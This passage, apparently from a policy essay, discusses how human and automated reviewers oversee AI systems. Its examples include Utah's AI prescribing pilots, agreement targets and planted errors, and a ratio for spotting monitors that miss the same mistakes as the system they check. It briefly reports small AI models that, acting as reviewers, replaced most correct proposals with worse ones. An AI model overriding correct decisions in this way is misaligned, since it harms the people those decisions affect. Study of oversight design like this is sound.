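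Reviewers may also object to protect their employer's interests rather than those of the people affected. The EDPS reports on an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender's trigger counted only overrides by its own staff, it might never respond to discrimination, so it should also count applicants' complaints and successful appeals.

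When reviewers must give reasons only for overrides, overriding takes more work than accepting, as it did at ICE. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove that imbalance, but at two minutes each, 200 explanations would take almost seven hours a month, and many would soon become stock phrases. The officer could instead explain 20 randomly chosen acceptances, which would take 40 minutes.

### The power to suspend a tool

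A reviewer who can suspend a tool can stop harm without first persuading the tool's owners. Utah's medical licensing board lacked that power in 2026, when the state let the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately because they were concerned that the system would authorize refills without enough clinical oversight.

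The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also pointed out that the board only advises the state, which retains "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They invited the board to examine the data, including how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

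Officials thus used the existence of human review as a reason not to suspend the tool, much as Green warned. Their answer was reasonable for the pilot's first phase, but it would not apply in the planned third phase, when physicians would check only a random sample. The state says it will advance the pilot only if the system proves safe, and that an established scoring procedure assesses the risk whenever a physician disagrees with the AI. A stronger arrangement would have let the board block the move to the next phase, even if it could not stop the pilot.

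If reviewers can suspend the tool, they may do so after a false alarm, and patients could then wait longer for a refill. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the effect of suspending depends heavily on the fallback, which here could be an earlier version of the tool or ordinary appointments.

### Review that becomes lighter over time

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos and health information, and the system can prescribe only topical treatments. Anything else goes to the company's clinicians.

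In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, instead said the middle stage covers about the next 500 patients (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

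The physician first vetoes prescriptions and later audits them. In the first stage, a correction can protect the patient before treatment starts. Later, it can only shorten a bad treatment or help the company fix the system. This design has physicians check prescriptions in advance when the least is known about the system, but 100 patients is a small test. A system that made a serious mistake in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without one. By the 500th patient, that chance would be below 1%. The second stage therefore adds a good deal of evidence, though the physician sees mistakes in that stage only after the system has issued the prescription. Fadul said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

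Another Utah pilot, with a company called Legion, sets targets for how often physicians agree with the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the targets are more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, physicians review monthly samples.

These targets are flawed because inattentive reviewers make them easier to reach. Suppose ten of the first 250 recommendations are wrong. If physicians catch all ten, agreement is 96% and the system fails, but if they catch only three, agreement is 98.8% and it passes. Planting a few known errors among the requests would show whether high agreement came from a good system or from weak review.

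Critics worry that reduced review becomes permanent. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". By contrast, the law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Price argues that clinicians are overextended and that tools that depend on them reach fewer patients. Experts would check random samples once a product is in use. Such a test should reveal whether a tool is safe only when an expert corrects it, before patients rely on it.

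The physicians who review Nolla's prescriptions have no formal say over how the pilot changes. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company, its subsidiary and two state offices must all sign any amendment to the company's plan. The agreement preserves one incentive for caution by barring the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The company sends the state monthly reports on patients served and outcomes observed. A physician's repeated objection would reach the state only if those reports included disagreements and the reasons for them.

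### When another machine does the reviewing

Software can review every case without getting tired, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more planted commands than people did. But an automated reviewer may miss the same problems as the system it reviews, especially if both were trained on similar data.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes the system makes. Researchers divide the rate at which the reviewer misses the system's own mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes planted from another source. If it misses 40% of the system's mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer and the system fail independently. A conventional program that checks a fixed rule, such as whether a payment exceeds a legal limit, is less likely than another AI model to share the system's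 errors. It can therefore be a better second reviewer, but only for errors the rule covers.

Automated reviewers can also make good decisions worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali (2026) had two small AI models review proposals that each selected one of seven policies. The correct choice was the policy closest to what everyone wanted among those that satisfied a rule protecting one group. When the models could replace any proposal, each replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

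Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer gave evidence that the proposal broke the protective rule and the replacement did not, in a form a simple program could check. This preserved all 96 correct proposals but blocked useful changes. In separate tasks about choosing public projects, some proposals obeyed the rules but weren't the best available. Without the evidence requirement, the two models could improve about half and about seven-eighths of these, respectively. With it, they could improve none. Broad power to override is therefore more valuable when many proposals are mediocre and riskier when most are already right. Larger models might make fewer bad replacements.

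A similar requirement for human reviewers might have prevented some of the bail judges' worse overrides. But reviewers could then act only on reasons that the people who wrote the requirement had foreseen. An officer who knew about a claimant's hospital stay could not use that if the only acceptable evidence was an error in the payment records. Automated reviewers have the same limitation, because somebody else decides what counts as a violation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore leaves the specification, accountability and the power to halt the system with people.

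### Redesigning the benefits office

The hypothetical benefits office can combine several of these designs. Its software ranks 10,000 claims a month by expected recovery, and an officer reviews the top 200. Under the new arrangement, only the city council may change the objective or remove an option from the officer's screen. Analysts may correct data and retrain the model, as long as it still predicts the same quantity. Managers may change how many claims the officer reviews.

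The officer now reviews 170 files from the top of the ranking, 20 drawn at random from the other claims, and ten with planted errors. The total is still 200, so each file still gets 36 minutes, but the office gives up its 30 lowest-ranked investigations. In the random files, the officer sees people the software would never select. With 240 random files a year, the office might discover a kind of error that the software overlooks, but would have too few files to measure it precisely.

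The new screen adds a box for the claimant's explanation and a button to phone them. An officer who rejects an investigation must say whether the facts are wrong, the claimant has a good explanation, or the software is set to detect the wrong thing. If there are ten objections of the same kind within three months, counting claimants' complaints and successful appeals, the analysts must run a test and report to the council within 60 days.

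Suppose the officer rejects ten investigations of people flagged only for irregular wages. The analysts take 100 past investigations of such claimants and give the files to caseworkers who haven't seen the scores. The office had recovered money in 60 of them. In 25 of those 60, the only evidence was an unanswered letter, and when the caseworkers phone these claimants and check their pay slips, they find that 20 owed nothing. The officer's objection was justified, though the software had accurately predicted what the office would recover. Retraining it on more records of the same kind would preserve the problem, because those records also treat an unanswered letter as evidence of debt.

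The analysts therefore simulate other objectives and publish the results, as the kidney committee did, so that claimants can comment before the council votes.

| Objective (170 investigations a month) | Recovered money that people owed | Recovered money that nobody owed | People investigated who owed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money recovered | €112,000 | €28,000 | 75 |
| Only money that evidence shows people owed | €120,000 | €4,000 | 50 |
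| The same, with a penalty for needless investigations | €106,000 | €3,000 | 30 |

Moving from the second objective to the third would spare 20 people a month an investigation, but the city would give up €14,000 it is owed, or €700 for each person spared. The officer's experience is relevant, but the council has to make this choice because it concerns how much money the city is willing to give up to avoid investigating honest claimants.

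During the test, the officer may suspend investigations that rest only on an unanswered letter, and the software replaces them with the next claims on the list. The suspension ends when the council votes. The council must publish its reasons and send them to the officer. It could still keep the original objective, but it would have to vote openly to continue collecting €28,000 a month from people who don't owe it.
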